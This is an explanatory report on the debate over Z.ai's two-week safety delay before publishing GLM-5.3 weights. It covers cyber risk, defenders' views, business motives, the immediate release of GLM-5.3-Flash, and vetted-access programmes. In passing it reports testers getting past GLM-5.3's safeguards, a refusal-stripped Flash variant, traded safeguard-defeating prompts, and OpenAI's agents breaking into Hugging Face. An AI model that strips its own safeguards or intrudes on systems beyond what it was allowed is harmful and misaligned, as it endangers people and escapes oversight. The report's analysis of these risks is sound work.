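Some observers saw the two-week delay as a sign that a Chinese developer was taking more care, while others thought it was too short to reduce the danger. Many defenders mainly wanted the weights. The delay also benefited Z.ai commercially, although nobody has shown that this motivated it. Flash drew much less comment, and no named commentator appears to have attributed its immediate release to a judgement that it was less dangerous.

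### Safety as a public reason for waiting

Gabriel Wagner, who researches AI governance at the Beijing AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, gave the most favourable reading on the day of the launch. He told Baptista and Chen that, to the best of his knowledge, this was "the first time a Chinese lab is publicly justifying a delayed open release" on safety grounds. He concluded that "open-weight risk management practices in China are becoming more sophisticated."

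Wagner's claim is about the reason Z.ai gave in public, so it would still be true if Chinese companies had often delayed weights for commercial reasons, or for safety reasons they kept private. Z.ai had held back weights before. Subscribers could use GLM-5.2 about three days before anyone could download it. Coding Plan users had GLM-5.1 by 31 March, according to a brief from VibeHub Media, and CnTechPost's *Zhipu open-sources flagship GLM-5.1 model and raises prices* (2026) reports that the weights followed about a week later. Z.ai does not appear to have given a safety reason for either delay.

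The earlier waits also suggest that the review caused only part of the August delay. If Z.ai would have sold GLM-5.3 for a week before publishing the weights anyway, the review delayed them by only one more week. Li Zixuan said the company had "added" two weeks, which suggests a longer delay, but Z.ai has not said when it would otherwise have released the weights.

Publicly citing strong cyber skills as the reason for a delay has some value, because customers and regulators can then ask why the company's next capable model doesn't get one. But Wagner spoke on 14 August, when Z.ai had only announced the review, so he could judge the company's intentions but not how well it would carry them out. Z.ai then published no results, and Anthropic's testers got past the released model's safeguards in most of their attempts. Those facts weaken the case that risk management had become more sophisticated,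 but they don't affect Wagner's narrower claim about a first.

### Why a short delay may not help

The unnamed critics in the Reuters article doubted that Z.ai's safeguards would hold once people could download and alter the model. In June, after the release of GLM-5.2, Roye Bass, who studies ransomware at the security firm Halcyon, had said that criminals could now download that model and build their own tools, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Until then, they had been buying what they needed from one another, including malicious chatbots, stolen API keys and prompts that defeat safeguards.

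If the danger starts when the weights become public, a delay only postpones it unless the developer makes the weights safer or decides not to publish them, or defenders use the time to repair their systems. The critics had little reason to expect that a review with a fixed end date would lead to safer weights or a decision not to publish.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the best-known warning in *The Defender's Window* on 17 August. He wrote that the latest open-weight model with strong cyber skills seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not name the model, but he said it was due at the end of August, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that he linked to the GLM-5.3 launch page.

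Brockman urged other organisations to search their own systems for flaws before attackers did, starting with anything connected to the internet, but he did not ask Z.ai to cancel the release. He gave the example of his personal website, a simple site with little to attack, which he had asked GPT-5.6 Sol to check. The model found 13 issues in about 15 minutes, including settings that would have let someone forge emails from him, and then spent about an hour fixing them.

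OpenAI sells the kind of help Brockman recommended. Two of his ten steps name OpenAI products, although he added that competitors' tools would also work. Z.ai's free weights also compete with OpenAI's paid models. Brockman's main example was awkward for OpenAI because its own agents broke into Hugging Face. Keeping a model's weights private had not prevented that attack, and Brockman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do.

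These interests are a reason to check his warning against other evidence. Government testers in the United States and Japan later confirmed that GLM-5.3 was good at writing exploits, as he had predicted. His prediction that the release would speed up attacks has much less support, since nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by early October.

A supporter of the delay could answer that even a little extra time is useful. AISI calls the misuse risk from releasing a highly cyber-capable model's weights persistent and irreversible, but it describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and the GLM-5.3 weights arrived in late August. The two-week delay was therefore only about a tenth of the time defenders had.

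Announcing the date may have helped defenders more than the extra days did. Brockman could tell companies that a capable model was due at the end of August because Z.ai had announced it. If Z.ai had published the weights on 14 August without notice, his readers would not have had that warning.

### Defenders outside the closed programmes

Wagner also described Z.ai's plan as "a kind of 'Project Glasswing' with Chinese characteristics", in which openness is an advantage. Small companies and volunteers who maintain free software are unlikely to be selected for Anthropic's programme, yet much of the internet runs on their code. Supporters of open release want them to have similar tools without applying to an American company.

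Engineers at the web-hosting company Vercel had already tested GLM-5.3 as a tool for scanning websites for bugs, and the company's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, expected the model's low cost to make it "a boon for defensive security work", according to WIRED's article, *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here*. The Batch also reported that GLM-5.3 was cheaper than Claude Opus 5, averaging $0.68 per task on the Artificial Analysis index compared with $2.34, though Claude Opus 5 scored three points higher.

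In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe made a broader version of the argument about the previous model. He considered open models dangerous and expected AI-driven attacks to become common, probably within the year. But he thought it was too late to contain the technology, and that defenders could catch up on years of neglected security work only by running AI agents throughout their networks.

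Other supporters care about who controls AI in general. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change thinks the best argument for openness is that it stops power from becoming heavily concentrated. Newsroom America's unsigned article *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reports her view. It also contrasts Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants more open American models, with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who favours caution. Both men have a commercial stake, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and Anthropic earns money from models that customers can't download.

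The Batch welcomed the release of weights that everyone can study, modify and run. It also suggested that the alarm about open models might exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 had not completed a single exploit on ExploitBench. That was a reasonable point in August, but GLM-5.3 later completed several exploits in the Japanese evaluation.

In *a year to fix security*, the software developer jyn raised a more serious problem for the argument that open models favour defenders. AI has made flaws very easy to find, but organisations still have to install the patches. Some critical systems need a technician on site or a carefully planned update to avoid an outage. A Linux kernel patch does not protect a power grid that runs Windows Server 2012. An attacker with the same model needs only one unpatched flaw, so faster discovery for everyone can help attackers first.

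Whether an open model helps defenders depends on how quickly they can fix their software. A company like Vercel can find a bug in its own service and repair it the same day, so an open model clearly helps it. A hospital may have to wait months for its supplier to send an update, and an open model could leave it worse off until then.

### Lambert's case that the skills will spread anyway

Nathan Lambert doubted that Z.ai's decision made much difference either way. On launch day he wrote in *GLM-5.3*, an article for his newsletter Interconnects, that strong cyber skills would inevitably spread across the economy, through another model if not through GLM-5.3. He thought Z.ai's request screening and monitoring were sensible, but wrote that "this type of safety barely matters when true open-weights are coming."

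Lambert based his argument on two trends. Many laboratories now build models close to the frontier, so the least careful of them determines how far a skill spreads. Models with these skills are also getting smaller, which makes them easier to modify and run. He wanted governments or industry coalitions to organise preparations across all software, because no company could manage the change alone. He did not conclude that developers should give up on safety.

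In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a call to action. Tom Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, read it as a sign that the agencies no longer believed anyone could restrict AI's offensive capabilities to well-meaning users.

Even if the spread is inevitable, its timing matters. In late October, two months after the GLM-5.3 weights came out, Irregular had not recorded a stronger result from any open model, according to AsiaOne. If Z.ai had kept the weights private, attackers might have waited months for an equally capable open model, and defenders could have used that time to install patches. However, Irregular has not tested every model, and another group might have reached the same level by training GLM-5.2 further.

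Lambert returned to the subject on 6 October, a week after Anthropic published its analysis. According to Blanco's *GLM-5.3*, he argued that the lack of serious attacks attributed to GLM-5.3 weakened the case for banning open models. jyn was much more worried than Lambert but also opposed removing the weights from American and European websites. jyn expected the weights to reappear on file-sharing sites and another laboratory to eventually release something as capable.

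### Publicity and business motives

The delay may also have served Z.ai's business, though commentators have hinted at this more often than they have argued it. KrASIA called cybersecurity "a new selling point" for the company, and Baptista and Chen noticed that Z.ai's promise of a "consistent and responsible" expansion of access echoed the language of Project Glasswing. Comparing a product with Mythos was already a way for Chinese companies to attract attention. In June, the security firm 360 said that its Tulongfeng system for finding vulnerabilities matched Mythos, a claim that nobody had independently verified.

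Z.ai's previous launch gave some reason for suspicion. It offered GLM-5.2 to subscribers on a Saturday, just after the US government had forced Anthropic to suspend two models. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, Lambert suggested that Z.ai was taking advantage of public irritation with Anthropic. He wrote that Chinese developers of open models had seized every chance for "easy marketing wins like this" over the past year or two.

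Z.ai also needed money. CnTechPost reported that its revenue more than doubled in 2025 to 724 million yuan, but its net loss was 4.72 billion yuan (roughly $690 million). eWeek quoted Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea as saying after the August launch that the company "remains on a completely unsustainable commercial footing". He expected growing use of AI agents to raise its costs and losses further.

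For two weeks, anyone who wanted GLM-5.3 had to get it from Z.ai or a partner. Demand was strong. In a separate article on Z.ai's sales to businesses, KrASIA described a salesperson who heard from more than a dozen customers within an hour of the launch. They wanted to know when the API would open. Others tried to reserve computing capacity, and the messages continued all weekend.

This shows that Z.ai could have benefited from the delay, but not that it planned the delay for that purpose. An internal message about sales, or a habit of holding back the weights of its best-selling models whatever their cyber skills, would be much better evidence of intent. Flash is evidence against that motive. The model had attracted many users as Ox Alpha, yet Z.ai gave up the chance to be its only host the same day it announced the model's name.

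Z.ai did not extend the review either. It announced the GLM-5.3 weights on 28 August, as promised, and noze's *GLM-5.3* dates their publication to 25 August, three days early. A company that mainly wanted to keep customers on its own servers would have been tempted to delay for another few weeks, and a safety review would have given it a respectable reason. The lack of further delay therefore counts against the idea that Z.ai used the review to prolong its hold on the model. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the review was for publicity, because a marketing campaign can also keep to a schedule.

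Investors were unimpressed at first. Z.ai's shares closed down 3.6% on the day of the launch, according to KrASIA, though the fall does not rule out that the company was seeking publicity.

Z.ai may also have had a political motive for the safety review. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. A visible safety review could help a Chinese developer argue that such rules were unnecessary. No reported statement from Z.ai confirms this motive, and Z.ai could have had it while also being concerned about safety.

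### How observers saw Flash

Most coverage presented Flash as a cheap, capable model and treated its anonymous trial as a good story. Raschka wrote about its architecture, and Laurent wrote about how it compared with GLM-5.3 for customers. An unsigned article in The Batch drew no conclusion from the contrast between Flash's release and the delay of GLM-5.3.

jyn is the clearest exception among named commentators. Writing about a week after the release, jyn treated Flash as the main danger because so many people could run it. One user had it working at about 20 tokens per second on an Nvidia graphics card that cost around $6,000. At that speed, it could write about 1.7 million tokens a day without anyone paying an API bill. A group called DealignAI also offered a version with the refusals removed. By the group's own account, that version scored 0% on a test of 320 harmful requests, which measures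 how often a model refuses.

jyn acknowledged that nobody had published CyberGym or ExploitBench scores for Flash, and guessed that they would be about the same as GLM-5.3's or slightly lower. That is a weak basis for calling Flash equally dangerous, since models with similar general abilities can differ greatly at writing exploits. jyn also allowed that removing refusals might make the model worse, and that turning a vague instruction into a working exploit might still take a lot of human help.

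Anthropic later reported that Flash had built an attack on Chrome, which gave jyn's fears some support. Le Fil IA concluded that anyone could now obtain this kind of offensive ability for the price of a lunch, but a single success is not enough to show that.

Observers could have read the immediate release in three ways:

| Reading of Flash's release | Did a named commentator make it? | What would support it |
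|---|---|---|
| Flash fell below a danger threshold that GLM-5.3 had crossed | None found | A written threshold, and cyber scores for Flash from before 26 August |
| Z.ai wanted many users quickly | None found as an explanation for skipping a review | Internal plans, or a statement about the choice of date |
| Z.ai was inconsistent | None found; jyn called Flash dangerous but did not mention the review | Scores showing that Flash was about as good at exploits as GLM-5.3 |

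The charge of inconsistency could hold even if Flash is somewhat weaker than GLM-5.3, because a weaker model could do more harm overall if far more people can run it. Flash has less than half as many parameters as GLM-5.3. On 14 August, 12 days before Z.ai released Flash, Lambert warned that models with strong cyber skills were getting smaller. A policy of reviewing only the flagship would miss that trend.

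In Z.ai's favour, a smaller model does not need the same delay if it cannot complete the most harmful tasks. Wide access to a model that always fails at browser exploits, for example, adds little to the risk of such exploits. Z.ai could have supported this argument with a single table of test results, but it did not publish one, so outsiders cannot tell whether it compared the two models or only thought to review the larger one.

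### Vetted access at OpenAI and Anthropic

The Batch contrasted Z.ai's "temporary guardrails" with the permanent approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for exploits. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme lets approved teams use GPT-Daybreak-Blue to investigate break-ins, analyse malicious software and improve the detection of attacks. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 similarly.

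Z.ai has a similar scheme for its own service, but people with the GLM-5.3 weights don't need to join it.

| | OpenAI and Anthropic | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use the strongest cyber functions | Approved organisations and teams | Approved partners and verified users on Z.ai's service; anyone who can run the weights |
| What the developer can do about misuse | Review requests and close the account | The same on its own service; nothing to a downloaded copy |
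| Main cost to defenders | They need approval and must send data to the company | They need expensive hardware or a host, and must supply their own safeguards |

The benefit of the American approach is also temporary. Fasano and colleagues explain that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give trusted defenders a head start before attackers had similarly capable models. GLM-5.3 ended much of that head start after four to five months. Anthropic can still refuse customers, but an attacker it refuses now has an alternative.

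How well vetted access works also depends on the developer's judgement about whom to approve. A programme that favours large companies will protect their software first. OpenAI has called on frontier AI companies to provide funding, training and "responsible model access", especially to under-resourced teams that defend critical infrastructure. That would address part of open-release supporters' complaint, although AI developers would still decide who qualified.

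### Chinese releases after August

One delay does not establish a practice. Z.ai treated its two August releases differently, releasing GLM-5.3-Flash openly but holding back the GLM-5.3 weights for a safety review. At the end of October, AsiaOne still described GLM-5.3 as Z.ai's flagship, so the company had apparently not yet had to decide whether a stronger successor needed a review. It is also unclear whether any other Chinese developer has since delayed the weights of a cyber-capable model, citing safety.

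The Chinese government may come to influence these decisions. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that policy analysts were warning in July, a month before GLM-5.3, that regulation might soon change. They saw a conflict between the security risks of open weights and a national strategy that had benefited from them.

The export controls that China proposed on 16 October would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The published weights of Flash and GLM-5.3 would therefore seem to be exempt. A new model might still need the simplified licence, because it is not public before its release. If so, outsiders would find it harder to tell whether a Chinese company was holding back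 weights to test them or waiting for a licence.
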